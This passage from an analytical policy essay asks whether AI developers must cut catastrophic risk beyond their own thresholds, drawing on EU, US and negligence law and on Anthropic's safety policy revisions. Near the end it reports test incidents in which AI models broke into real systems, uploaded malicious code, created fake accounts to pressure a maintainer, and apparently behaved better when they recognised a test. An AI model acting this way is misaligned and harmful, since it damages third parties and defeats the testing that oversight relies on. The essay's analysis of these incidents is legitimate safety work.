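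A state-of-the-art duty would also differ from an open-ended one. It would become stricter as the technology improved, so a developer could not rely on a 2025 filter in 2030. But it might require an expensive new technique that adds little safety, while omitting a cheap precaution that nobody regards as advanced. It would also become stricter only if somebody advanced the field.

### What the earlier drafts required

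The European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) included a duty to keep reducing risk once it was acceptable, but that duty was gone four months later.

| Version | What safety measures had to achieve | Standard for the measures |
|---|---|---|
| Second draft | reduce risks to acceptable levels | proportional and state of the art |
| Third draft | reduce risks to acceptable levels, "and further reduce systemic risk as appropriate" | proportionate and state of the art |
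| Final text | ensure that risks are acceptable | appropriate |

The second draft came close to ruling out an open-ended duty. It said that state-of-the-art measures "are not always those that mitigate all risks to the greatest extent", and it encouraged developers to consider any benefits a safeguard would sacrifice.

The words added in the third draft would have given the AI Office a direct argument for the second filter. The wording was weak, since "as appropriate" leaves a lot to judgment. But the same draft defined proportionality to mean that a measure should not impose a burden excessive for what it achieves. Together, the two passages describe a duty to keep reducing risk until further measures would be too burdensome for their benefit, without the British bias towards safety.

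In their statement on the final text, the chairs mention difficult trade-offs and legal constraints but don't explain this change. They may have thought that the clause went further than Article 55 allows, or that "appropriate" already covered it. A developer that refuses the second filter can point out that the drafters considered such a duty and left it out. The AI Office could reply that the Code doesn't replace the Act. According to the third draft, a gap in the Code "does not absolve" developers of their responsibility to assess and mitigate systemic risks, and Article 55 has not changed.

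### "As far as possible" in the rules for high-risk systems

The Commission's April 2021 draft was much stricter for high-risk systems, requiring companies to eliminate or reduce risks "as far as possible" through design and development. *Acceptable Risks in Europe's Proposed AI Act* (Fraser and Bello y Villarino, 2023) traces the phrase to European law on medical devices. The Commission borrowed the phrase but left out the definition that lets device makers weigh safety against benefit to patients.

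European regulation of medical devices suggests how a duty to reduce risk regardless of cost might work in practice. In 2010 the European Commission objected to an international standard that treated "as far as possible" as similar to "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP). The standards body then clarified that, in Europe, manufacturers had to reduce every risk without considering cost. Organisations that certify devices said they were unsure when manufacturers could stop reducing risk. Some consultants advised clients to put any cost calculations in a separate document, so the rule encouraged companies to hide reasoning that inspectors would want to see.

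Fraser and Bello y Villarino concluded that the phrase was unworkable for AI, because a company can always add one more safeguard. They expected companies to stop at the "state of the art" instead, which would leave standards bodies and large technology firms to decide how much risk reduction was enough. They noted that Google had just announced it would "recalibrate" how much AI risk it would accept, to keep up with OpenAI.

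They preferred a reasonableness test, which weighs the likelihood and severity of harm against the cost of a precaution and its effect on the product's usefulness. They conceded that this test gives companies room to decide in their own favour, and that the stricter phrase at least signals that regulators won't tolerate recklessness. In response, they proposed weighting the test towards caution and suggested ALARP as a compromise.

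Legislators accepted part of this argument. The European Commission's *Article 9*, which shows the law as of 27 July 2026, no longer contains "as far as possible". It requires companies to reduce risks "in as far as technically feasible", a phrase that came from the European Parliament. It covers only risks that a company can "reasonably" mitigate or eliminate through design or by giving users technical information. But legislators did not adopt Parliament's proposals that risks be "reasonably judged" acceptable or that safeguards be weighed against the system's benefits. Ebers (2024) criticises the Act for having no risk-benefit analysis.

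The objection to the original wording still partly applies, because an extremely expensive safeguard may be technically feasible, just as it may be possible. Fraser and Bello y Villarino recognised this problem in Parliament's draft and relied on its references to reasonableness elsewhere to soften the phrase, but only some of those references survived.

In a later article, *Risk, reasonableness, and residual harm under the EU AI Act*, Teichmann (2025) argues that the Act already contains the compromise they wanted, because its rules for high-risk systems are ALARP in substance. That would be a sensible way to apply the rules, and it gives both halves of Article 9(5) a function. On this reading, "acceptable" sets the maximum risk a company may leave, and "technically feasible" requires it to reduce risk further where it can.

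But the article mentions neither gross disproportion nor cost. The only basis for considering cost is wording such as "reasonably" and "appropriate balance", which could equally support ordinary cost-benefit analysis, with no bias towards safety. The Act also lists support for innovation among its aims, which points towards the more lenient test.

It isn't even certain that the duty continues once the risk is acceptable. Article 9(5) first requires measures that leave an acceptable residual risk, and then lists what companies must ensure when choosing them:

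- reduce risks through design, as far as is technically feasible;
- where appropriate, control the risks that design cannot eliminate;
- give users information and, where appropriate, training.

Read literally, the first item applies even to a risk that is already acceptable. But the list also looks like the usual safety engineering preference for safer design over warnings. If that is all it is, it covers only how a company reaches an acceptable level of risk and has no effect afterwards. I would be surprised if companies voluntarily chose the stricter, literal reading.

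No court has had to choose between these readings, because the rules are not yet in force. A July 2026 amendment postponed them to December 2027 for some systems and August 2028 for others. Even on the strictest reading, they would not require the second filter for a general-purpose model as such. The clearest candidate for an open-ended duty in European AI law applies to software that screens job applicants, while the rules for models that might help with biological weapons are vaguer.

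### California and New York

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, places its main duties on developers that have annual revenue above $500 million and train models with more than 10²⁶ operations. Each must write, publish and comply with a framework that describes how it sets thresholds for dangerous abilities and applies safeguards. The state's attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million for a violation.

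The duty to comply makes a developer's voluntary promises legally binding, but the developer still decides what to promise. If its framework accepts a success rate of 1 in 100 and it is already at 1 in 300, SB 53 gives it no reason to install the second filter. It can also weaken the framework, provided it publishes the new version with a justification within 30 days. A cautious lawyer might even advise against promising to reduce risk as far as is reasonable, since breaking that promise could lead to a penalty.

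New York came closer to imposing an open-ended duty. The RAISE Act, as the legislature passed it in June 2025, barred large developers from releasing a model that would create an "unreasonable risk of critical harm", such as the death or serious injury of 100 people. A risk can be unreasonable because it is very large or because the developer could easily have reduced it. The second meaning would have covered the missing filter. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill in December 2025 after agreeing on amendments with the legislature. The amended law, which takes effect in January 2027, drops the ban and, like California's law, requires developers to publish a framework and follow it.

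An earlier California bill, SB 1047, would have imposed a general duty of care on developers of the largest models. They would have had to take "reasonable care" to avoid producing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of causing or enabling a critical harm, such as mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024, arguing that it focused on the largest models and could miss smaller ones just as dangerous.

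The bill also listed factors for a court to consider when judging whether a developer had taken reasonable care, including the quality of the developer's safety plan, how faithfully it followed the plan, and how the plan compared with those of similar developers. None of these factors was decisive. A developer could have followed its plan perfectly and still have broken the law because the plan was too weak, a possibility that SB 53 leaves out.

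Supporters argued, with some justification, that the bill mostly restated a duty developers already owed under negligence law. But it would also have let the attorney general sue before anyone was hurt if a violation posed an imminent threat to public safety.

### Negligence and the Hand formula

Negligence law lets people recover damages from someone whose lack of reasonable care injured them. Its best-known test comes from a case about a barge, the *Anna C*, which sank in New York Harbor in January 1944 while carrying flour for the United States government. The man in charge had been ashore for 21 hours when a tug's crew adjusted the mooring lines and the barge drifted away. It hit a tanker, whose propeller made a hole in the barge's hull. If someone had been aboard to raise the alarm, nearby tugs could have kept it afloat.

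The court had to decide whether her owner was partly to blame. In *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), Judge Learned Hand compared three quantities: the burden of a precaution (B), the probability of an accident (P) and the loss it would cause (L). The owner is negligent if it fails to take a precaution when

B < P × L

Hand concluded that the owner should have had someone aboard during working hours in daylight, when the harbour was busy.

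Most precautions reduce a risk without removing it, so the burden of a precaution should be compared with the loss it would prevent. Once a company has taken one precaution, it must apply the same test to the next. Hand's formula therefore creates an open-ended duty, which resembles ALARP without the gross disproportion requirement. The £20m safeguard in the earlier worked example becomes compulsory at a yearly probability of about 1 in 3,000 under the British test and 1 in 300 under Hand's formula.

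Courts seldom do this calculation because, as Fraser and Bello y Villarino explain, precise probabilities and values are too hard to assign. Judges instead look for an obvious disproportion between the risk and the precautions. That makes negligence easier to apply to frontier AI than the formula suggests, but also harder to predict. The second filter is an easy case because it adds so little burden, but a safeguard that delayed a model by six months would be a hard one.

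Unlike standards based on industry practice, negligence law can also require precautions that most of an industry has not adopted. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), two tugs lost their barges in a storm off the New Jersey coast. The tugs had no working radio sets, so their crews missed the weather forecasts. Few tug owners supplied radios at the time, but Judge Hand still held the owners liable, because a whole industry may be too slow to adopt a useful device. By the same reasoning, a developer could not defend the missing filter by showing that its competitors didn't have one either.

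### Why obeying a statute is usually not enough

A company that obeys every relevant statute can still be negligent. American courts generally treat compliance as evidence of reasonable care, but not as conclusive proof. Legislators usually set a minimum for a whole industry, and they can't foresee every cheap precaution a particular company might discover.

In *Wyeth v. Levine* (2009), a musician lost her forearm after a clinic injected an anti-nausea drug in a dangerous way. The Supreme Court upheld a verdict that the manufacturer should have given a stronger warning, even though the federal regulator had approved the drug's warning label. Federal approval blocks such claims mainly where Congress has overridden state law. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the court blocked a claim over a heart catheter because a federal statute barred states from adding their own requirements to devices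 that had passed full federal review.

Compliance with SB 53 would be a particularly weak defence against a negligence claim, since a developer that follows its framework has only met a standard it wrote itself. If Congress passed an AI law that overrode state negligence claims, the federal standard might become the only one a developer has to meet.

The duty also has serious gaps. Someone injured in a biological attack would have to show that the missing filter made a difference, and the developer would blame the attacker. Nobody could sue after human extinction. Damages also can't exceed what the company is able to pay. If the event in the worked example would cost £20 billion and the developer is worth £5 billion, the developer has a financial reason to buy the £20 million safeguard only when the yearly probability reaches 1 in 75.

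### The lawsuits so far

Courts have begun to consider negligence claims against AI companies, but these claims concern harm to individuals. The mother of a 14-year-old boy who killed himself after long conversations with a chatbot sued Google and the chatbot's maker, Character Technologies. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida allowed her negligence and product liability claims to proceed. The companies agreed to settle in January 2026, so no jury decided which precautions they should have taken.

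In a more ambitious case, Public Citizen and other nonprofits sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco on November 12, 2026 (*Claims Journal*, November 2026). They want the court to stop further development of the most advanced models, and they cite the companies' own warnings that AI could threaten humanity. The suit relies on California's law against unfair business practices, which allows a court to intervene before harm happens. Under one test California courts use, a judge weighs a practice's usefulness against the harm to its victims.

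That is similar to the weighing in an open-ended duty, but the plaintiffs want the court to halt an industry, which a judge would find much harder to order than a cheap filter. The case is weeks old, and even a ruling for the companies might not settle whether they must adopt particular safeguards.

Chatbot subscribers also sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI in September 2026, according to the Associated Press, claiming that the companies' leaders had formed an illegal agreement between competitors by publicly supporting slower AI development. That case is at an early stage too. A developer that installs the second filter on its own faces little risk from such a claim, but it might face more if it first asks its rivals to agree to do the same.

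## Do developers reduce risk further than their own thresholds demand?

Developers sometimes reduce risk further than their thresholds demand, but their published policies rarely oblige them to. In 2026 Anthropic delayed training a new model and finished a safety project months early, though no threshold required either. But it also made several thresholds harder to reach as its models approached them, and withdrew what many people had taken for a promise to stop if it could not keep risks acceptable. Most of the evidence concerns Anthropic because it publishes more of its reasoning than its competitors do.

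### Where the frameworks let a developer stop

In most frontier safety frameworks, developers promise certain safeguards once a model reaches a capability threshold, such as the ability to help a novice make a biological weapon. Anthropic published the first framework in September 2023, and 11 other companies have since adopted similar ones, according to Williams and Freund in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. This design lets a developer stop reducing risk while its model is below the threshold, or once the promised safeguards are in place for a model above it. An open-ended duty would apply in both situations.

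The main frameworks of 2025 used different words for the second stopping point. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, revised that April, required safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm before the company released a model with "High" capability. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* of September 2025 required the company to show that it had reduced the risk to a manageable level. Under Meta's *Frontier AI Framework* of February 2025, the company could not release a high-risk model until safeguards reduced the risk to "moderate".

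xAI, now SpaceX's AI division, gave a number. Its August 2025 framework accepted a model that answered fewer than 1 in 20 of the restricted questions in its tests. A model that answered 1 in 50 would pass, and the criterion gave xAI no reason to try for 1 in 100. A cheap second filter that halved an already acceptable rate would have been optional under all four frameworks.

*Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) graded all 12 companies' frameworks against 65 weighted criteria drawn from risk management in safety-critical industries. The criteria cover how a company finds, analyses and treats risks, and how it governs the whole process. Scores ranged from 8 to 35 per cent, with a median of 18. Hardly any company stated in numbers how much risk it would tolerate, or named a capability level at which it would pause development. Without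 a stated tolerance, an outsider can't tell how much residual risk a company has accepted, or whether it has any reason to reduce risk further.

They also calculated that a company would score 52 per cent if it adopted all the best practices in the 12 documents. The median company could therefore nearly triple its score by copying promises its competitors had already made. It would be hard to argue that all of those promises are too burdensome. But the grades apply to documents, and a company may do more or less than it has written down. The study also predates Anthropic's 2026 rewrite.

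### Marginal risk and a moving baseline

Under several frameworks, developers judge a model by its marginal risk, the risk it adds to a baseline, usually the models already on the market. Meta's test was whether a model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe. OpenAI's framework let the company relax its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first have to confirm that the risk had changed, announce the adjustment, and judge that it would not meaningfully increase the overall risk.

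A sound argument supports this. A filter prevents an attack only if the attacker can't get the same help elsewhere. In the earlier example, a £20m safeguard protects against an event that would kill 10,000 people. If that event has a yearly probability of 1 in 100, the British test would require the developer to spend up to £600m on the safeguard. If nine in ten of the attackers it blocked would switch to another company's model, the limit falls to £60m and the developer must still buy it. If 99 in 100 would switch, the limit falls to £6m and the developer may refuse to buy it.

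A limit set relative to existing models lets total risk keep growing, because each release becomes part of the baseline for the next. Suppose each new model may increase the risk from the models already available by up to 10 per cent. If each uses its full allowance, total risk more than doubles after eight releases, although no developer has exceeded its limit.

Marginal risk can also be close to zero for every developer at once. If five companies sell equally dangerous models without filters, adding a filter to one model barely reduces the risk, because attackers can use the other four. Each company can correctly report that its own model adds little risk, even though the risk would fall a lot if all five installed filters.

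Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) places some checks on this kind of argument. Anthropic must acknowledge when a model poses a significant risk in absolute terms, even if its marginal contribution is small. If marginal risk plays a major role in a decision to proceed, both the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that helps choose the directors, must approve the report that justifies the decision. Anthropic must also explain how its safeguards compare with its competitors' and what it has done to encourage regulation. These rules put the argument before more people, but they don't limit the total risk.

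### What version 3 of Anthropic's policy changed

Anthropic's policy used to contain something close to a limit, which the company described as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless its safeguards kept the risks below acceptable levels. Version 3, which took effect on February 24, 2026, dropped that language. It separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of what its competitors do from what it believes the whole industry would have to do to keep catastrophic risk low. The table summarises the July 2026 revision.

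| What the models can do | Anthropic's own plan | Its recommendation for the industry |
|---|---|---|
| Help people with basic training make known chemical or biological weapons | Maintain or improve its current protections | A strong argument that individuals and small teams won't become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe |
| Replace the rare experts needed to develop new weapons of this kind | Extend protections at least as strong to more uses, and advise policymakers | The same argument for well-funded teams, probably with much stronger security |
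| Carry out sabotage in settings where people rely on them heavily | Report on the models' abilities and behaviour, its monitoring and the level of risk | A strong argument that the models won't carry out sabotage that makes a later catastrophe much more likely |
| Automate AI research or dramatically speed it up | Ambitious security projects, extensive logging, alignment tests and published reports | A strong argument covering top-tier states, malicious employees and the models themselves |

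Anthropic expects to meet its own recommendations for the industry in the first and third rows, though it does not guarantee this. It makes no such prediction for the other two, new kinds of weapon and automated AI research, where the recommended safeguards are the most demanding.

The plan in the first row comes nearest to a duty to keep improving. Anthropic promises "equally or more robust measures over time", so it must not weaken its protections, but "equally" allows it to leave them unchanged.

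Anthropic's main reason for the change is that the overall risk depends on every developer. It argues that if careful companies paused while others carried on, the least careful would set the pace and the careful ones would lose their ability to do useful safety research. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), the announcement of the rewrite, adds several practical difficulties. Tests often couldn't settle whether a model had passed a threshold, and governments had moved slowly. One company might be unable to achieve some of the strongest safeguards alone, and the research organisation RAND had concluded that nobody could yet reach the highest security level it defined.

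Williams and Freund also report an argument that the old policy gave Anthropic an incentive not to admit that a model had crossed a threshold. Crossing one could force the company to adopt very expensive safeguards or stop altogether.

The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, credits Anthropic for announcing the change before it had to act on the old promise. But he argues that the company broke promises other people had relied on, and that this will make it harder for laboratories and governments to trust each other. In a companion post, he reads the new policy as containing almost no meaningful commitments about releasing models, since Anthropic promises to make a good argument but decides for itself what counts as one.

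The old commitment was weaker than many people thought. Williams and Freund note that even the first version let Anthropic loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless competitor being about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version broadened this to cover any competitor that was about to pass a threshold without equivalent safeguards. They conclude that the important change is in the starting point. Anthropic used to begin with strong safeguards that it could lower if competitors did less, whereas it now begins with weaker ones that it will raise if competitors do more or if it has a clear lead.

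They were unhappy with Anthropic's rewrite at first but came to view it more favourably, mainly because they prefer honest plans to promises a company won't keep. That is a reasonable defence of Anthropic's candour, but the public has still lost the company's word that it would stop at a certain level of risk. In the terms used for older industries, Anthropic replaced a limit with a programme of continuing improvement, while British nuclear operators are subject to both.

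Anthropic clarified in April 2026 that it remains free to pause whenever it thinks doing so is appropriate. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, its chief executive, Amodei (2026), writes that the company would stop if it came to believe nobody could build AI safely. Outsiders cannot tell from either statement what evidence would be enough for the company to pause or stop.

### The promise closest to an open-ended duty

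Anthropic's policy has three clauses about competitors. Under one, if Anthropic has a highly capable model and clear evidence that nobody else will soon have one, it will delay development until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. Under another, if all its competitors at that level can make such an argument, Anthropic will match or exceed their overall safety, and delay if necessary. Both of these clauses require strong evidence about other companies' unreleased models, and Anthropic will seldom have that evidence.

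The third clause, "general upleveling", is more likely to matter. If a competitor adopts a safeguard significantly better than Anthropic's equivalent, and Anthropic could do the same at similar or lower cost, Anthropic must make a significant effort to match it, but need not delay a model to do so. This could oblige Anthropic to reduce a risk it already considered acceptable.

But the clause compares Anthropic's cost with the competitor's, not with the harm the safeguard would prevent. A very cheap filter remains optional if no competitor has thought of it, as does a valuable safeguard that costs Anthropic twice as much as it costs the competitor. In effect, the clause works like the British requirement to follow good practice, except that a single competitor can establish the practice.

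Anthropic must also explain in its periodic Risk Reports whether the benefits of its models justify the remaining risks. Unlike ALARP, this test doesn't require comparing the cost of each further safeguard with the harm it would prevent. Suppose a model brings £10 billion of benefits and £1 billion of expected harm, and a £1 million filter would halve the harm. The model passes Anthropic's test without the filter because its benefits clearly outweigh its harm. ALARP would still require the filter, which would prevent £500 million of expected harm for £1 million.

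The rest of Anthropic's programme is in its Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of dated goals. The company calls the goals ambitious but achievable, and says they are not hard commitments. It says it will try to avoid weakening goals merely because it has failed to meet them. California's SB 53 is unlikely to make the goals binding, because Anthropic uses a separate document, the Frontier Compliance Framework, to meet its legal obligations. Anthropic would therefore probably face some embarrassment but no penalty for missing a roadmap goal.

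### Safeguards that no threshold required

In May 2025, Anthropic began applying stricter protections, known as ASL-3, to relevant models, including filters that block dangerous questions about chemistry and biology. The company says it has taken such steps as a precaution when it couldn't tell whether a model had passed the threshold. But its policy at the time required it to make a positive case that a model was far enough below the threshold, so adding the safeguards was close to compulsory once it could no longer make that case.

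The automated testing project is a clearer example. Anthropic gave itself until January 1, 2027 to develop a way of finding jailbreaks (tricks that get around a model's safeguards) at least as good as the outside researchers it pays through its bug bounties. Anthropic's *Previous goals*, an archive of the roadmap, records that the company finished on October 6, 2026. Anthropic compared the two methods on eight questions for each of three generations of its biological weapons filter. The automated system did better in 23 of the 24 comparisons and tied in the other. It took a day or two, while the outside researchers had taken weeks or months.

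Anthropic chose that test and assessed its own results. Finding a jailbreak also reduces risk only if someone then fixes the filter. Still, the project gives the company a much faster way to find weaknesses, and it was ready before the threshold for which Anthropic had planned it.

Delays are stronger evidence because they cost money. *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical blog post by Tech Trenches, cites Amodei's statement that Anthropic held back its Mythos model from February to June 2026. He thought the company had probably lost much of a several-month lead as a result. On November 30, he announced that Anthropic had postponed its next model's pretraining, the long first stage in which a model acquires its basic abilities, from November to January.

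According to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (2026), Anthropic wanted better security and closer alignment with human values before it went ahead. No safety incident had caused the delay. It had moved dozens of engineers from improving models to safety and related work, and was moving more than 100 others. Smaller capabilities research projects continued, which would recover some of the lost time. Amodei said he would extend the delay if he wasn't satisfied by January.

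Anthropic's delay went further than its policy, since nothing in its plan for automated AI research requires one. But Tech Trenches points out that outsiders never saw the original November date and won't see when training begins. The company also decides when its own security is good enough. The blog still accepts that some delay happened, because on October 26 Anthropic had already disclosed a delay of more than a month in its share prospectus, where a false statement carries legal risk.

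Anthropic also announced that it would wait 14 days before using any new frontier model for research on making later models more capable. Safety research is exempt, and the company decides which projects qualify. A project that makes a model follow instructions more reliably could plausibly count as either safety or capabilities research.

*Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (The Next Web, October 2026) reported that Moonshot, the Chinese developer of the Kimi models, had removed material on cyberattacks from the model's training. This reduced the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5 to 81 per cent. The change may make the model less useful to customers who want strong hacking skills for legitimate security work.

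The previous Kimi model had scored only 33 per cent, however. Removing the material cancelled about a sixth of the increase, so the new model was still far better at hacking than the old one. The safeguard made this model less risky to release, but the risk from Moonshot's models as a whole still rose. Anyone checking whether risk is falling over time would have to count both effects.

### Reasons for stopping

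The updates to Anthropic's roadmap contain a few entries that would belong in an options record. One study was to examine how the company would work under extreme security. In May 2026, the company postponed it from May 15 to September 30. It said that the same staff could improve safety more by strengthening existing systems, and that it doubted isolated networks would be feasible within a year or two. It later finished most of the study but did little on physical security.

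In October the company explained why it had stopped routinely checking a sample of its training data against the written principles it trains its models to follow. The checks had found nothing that its other reviews missed, and a later repeat also found nothing. Under an open-ended duty, a company should try measures, drop those that add little, and publish its reasons, as this one did.

In the same update, however, Anthropic retired the whole goal that included those checks, while admitting that it had tested its alignment arguments less extensively than it had intended. The revised roadmap has dated goals for security, misuse and policy, but no new one for alignment, where Anthropic promises only to keep the published principles up to date and to say more later.

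These entries cover goals that Anthropic had already announced. A safeguard that managers rejected early would leave no public record, and the company gives no cost figures that an outsider could check. Its Risk Reports serve a different purpose. The chapter on misaligned models in Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) centers on claims such as low expected harm from known misalignment. A developer can support all of these claims without discussing what else it could have done.

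Developers withhold some of the missing information deliberately. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces a statement by Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish about an outside review of how quickly the company's research was speeding up. He accepted that Anthropic's heavy redactions made the review harder for others to check, but argued that the details could help competitors go faster. He may well be right, but the redactions leave the public relying on people who have seen the data.

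### Thresholds that moved

A company can also stay within its thresholds by changing them. Anthropic has revised its policy repeatedly since 2023 and explained most of the changes in its changelog.

| Date | Change | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | A model's ability to copy itself and survive without human help leads to more testing and preparation, where it used to trigger stronger safeguards automatically | Weaker consequence |
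| May 2025 | The ASL-3 security standard excludes all sophisticated insiders; it had excluded only those working for a state | Narrower safeguard |
| February 2026 | The threshold for a model that could do the work of an entry-level researcher disappears | Higher threshold |
| April 2026 | "Doubling" refers to the pace of AI progress, and not to researchers' productivity | Rules out an easier reading |
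| July 2026 | The research threshold is not met if AI's contribution merely offsets a slowdown from other causes | Rules out another easier reading |

The timing of two changes looks bad. Anthropic narrowed its security standard in the same month it first put that standard into effect. On February 10, 2026, Anthropic said that its Claude Opus 4.6 model had not crossed the entry-level researcher threshold, but that ruling this out was getting harder. Two weeks later, version 3 removed the threshold, along with the promise to make a case that Anthropic had reduced the risks from misaligned models to acceptable levels. Anthropic had already published a report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6, as it had promised to do for models of that strength whether or not they crossed the threshold.

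The new threshold is hard to measure, and Anthropic concedes that it has struggled to turn it into a workable test. Anthropic counts the pace of progress as doubled when one year brings as much progress as two years would have brought before. If normal progress multiplies a model's effective training resources by 9 in a year, the doubled pace multiplies them by 81. To meet the threshold, AI must also plausibly be responsible for much of the increase, and the trend must seem likely to accelerate further.

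Anthropic's August report put the acceleration at less than a factor of 2. According to *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026), the evaluation organisation METR saw the private version and calculated a factor of 1.97 from the company's own figures. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the models was low but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the threshold by July 15. Most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking the models had not. When the result is this close, a small change in the definition can decide whether the safeguards apply.

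On November 10, Anthropic announced in a filing to American financial regulators that it had met the threshold. It based this on its expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress, without waiting for current models to show the full acceleration. That counts against the idea that it will always redefine a threshold to avoid crossing it. It also fits the argument for version 3, that a company would be more honest about crossing a threshold if doing so no longer forced it to stop. For the same reason, however, the admission committed Anthropic to little new work. Its policy now required it to carry out projects that it had mostly started, and the company said it was still evaluating the implications.

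OpenAI has changed what it tracks as well. It once treated persuasion as a category of catastrophic risk and rated GPT-4o "medium" for it, the highest rating it allowed for release. The April 2025 revision of its framework removed the category and left persuasion to its other policies. OpenAI may have had good reasons to think those policies suited the problem better, but later models could no longer fail the framework by being too persuasive.

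### Tests that reached real systems

The clearest evidence of neglected precautions comes from developers' own safety tests. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, September 2026) describes four cases in which Claude models broke into real outside systems. Testers had told the models they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. One model uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. Meta and Google confirmed that their models had also entered real companies' systems during tests.

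A developer could have prevented Anthropic's four incidents by checking that the test computers had no route to the internet. Capability thresholds did not prompt that check, because they mostly concern what a model can do and which safeguards it needs before release. An open-ended duty would also have covered the tests. Under the British approach, the testers would have considered whether they could remove the hazard by disconnecting the network before they relied on instructions to the model.

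Hindsight may make this precaution look more obvious than it was, as it did with the unsupported wall that killed Joseph Edwards. The companies also disclosed what had happened. But three of the best-funded developers had similar failures within a few months, so the weakness was probably in normal industry practice. In 1932, tugboat owners cited normal industry practice to defend their lack of radios, and Judge Hand rejected that defense.

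Anthropic concluded that its models had behaved recklessly, discounting evidence that their surroundings were real. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, by thezvi, reproduces a critic's complaint that the company had earlier told Congress, in a letter it later walked back, that the incidents were best understood as a result of the configuration error. Recklessness calls for changes in training as well as the better network checks needed to fix a configuration error.

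A separate test by the UK government's AI Security Institute gives some evidence about whether that training is improving. In July 2026 the institute deliberately gave Claude Mythos 5 internet access and switched off its safeguards against hacking. The model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to put pressure on the project's maintainer. *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (October 2026) reports that newer Claude models attacked less often when the institute replayed the scenario. But the newer models also said more often that they were being tested, so some may have behaved better only because they recognised the test.

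## Why would a company stop at the limit, and why might it go further?

A company has a financial reason to stop at the limit because most of the harm from a catastrophe would fall on other people. It may go further if its customers, neighbours or managers want it to, or if it expects the law to tighten. Pulp mills have often polluted far less than their permits allowed, though some of the pressure on them came from people who could see and smell the pollution.

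### Whose losses count

Suppose a safety measure costs $30m and removes a 1 in 100 chance of a disaster that would do $10 billion of damage. It averts $100m of expected harm, so society gains $70m. But the company is worth only $2 billion, so victims could recover at most a fifth of their losses before it went bankrupt. The measure therefore saves the company only $20m in expected losses, which is less than the $30m it costs, so the company declines.

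Society would keep adding measures until the next one cost as much as the harm it averted. A company that cares only about profit adds a measure only if

C < s × B

where C is the cost of the measure, B is the expected harm it averts, and s is the share of that harm the company would pay for. Here s is 20 per cent, and the company would adopt the measure only if s were above 30 per cent. Doubling the damages that courts award would make no difference, because the company already can't pay. Large AI developers are worth far more than $2 billion, but the worst harms would exceed the assets of any company.

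The table changes one part of the example at a time.

| Change | Cost to the company | Gain to the company | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $30m | $20m | declines |
| Victims could trace the disaster to the company only half the time | $30m | $10m | declines |
| The measure delays a product, and rivals take $15m of profit | $45m | $20m | declines |
| A regulator has a 1 in 4 chance of detecting the refusal, and would fine the company $60m | $30m | $35m | adopts |
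| The law requires insurance for the full $10 billion, and the insurer prices the risk correctly | $30m | $100m | adopts |
| Safer products bring in $12m of extra profit from customers | $30m | $32m | adopts |

Fines work here because the regulator can impose them before a disaster, while the company still has money, but they have to be large enough. California's maximum penalty of $1m for breaking a published safety framework would not close the $10m gap even if the company were certain to pay it.

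Insurance encourages the company to take the measure only if the insurer can tell whether it has, and charges less if so. Otherwise the company pays the same premium whether or not it takes the measure, and has less reason to be careful than if it were uninsured. A company that could choose its own cover would also have little reason to buy more than $2 billion of it, since it can't lose more than it has. Customers will pay for protection against harm to themselves, but probably much less for protection against an attack on strangers.

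A limit gives a company an extra reason to reduce risk only until it meets the limit. If exceeding the limit brings a $500m fine, the company will spend heavily to get below it. After that, it no longer faces the fine, so a further measure is worthwhile only if it reduces the company's own losses by more than it costs. *Explaining Corporate Environmental Performance* (Kagan, Gunningham and Thornton, 2003) makes the same criticism of fixed standards, which give firms no encouragement to go beyond the minimum.

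Below the limit, the British test with a disproportion factor of 10 would require the company to spend up to $1 billion on this measure, 50 times the $20 million that its own interest justifies. The law has to supply the incentive to spend the rest, and it can do so only if someone can show that the company refused a measure it should have taken.

### How a vague duty turns into paperwork

A company under a vague duty can also respond by creating policies and departments that look like compliance. *Institutionalized Organizations* (Meyer and Rowan, 1977) explains why this can happen without anyone intending to deceive. Organisations adopt the offices and procedures that society regards as proper because doing so brings them money and public trust, whether or not the procedures work. But general rules often fit particular jobs badly, so staff who followed every rule would get less done, and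 close inspection would expose the mismatch. The organisation therefore keeps its formal structure but lets daily work depart from it, which Meyer and Rowan call decoupling.

Meyer and Rowan expect this mostly where outsiders can't easily judge results. A factory that makes faulty bolts soon loses customers, but a school can count its graduates more easily than it can show what they learned. Preventing rare catastrophes is an extreme case, since accident records show so little about whether prevention is working. Meyer and Rowan also argue that outsiders help organizations keep up appearances. Boards and government agencies often accept credentials without checking the work, since checking is disruptive and implies distrust. Their paper is theoretical and doesn't measure how often any of this happens.

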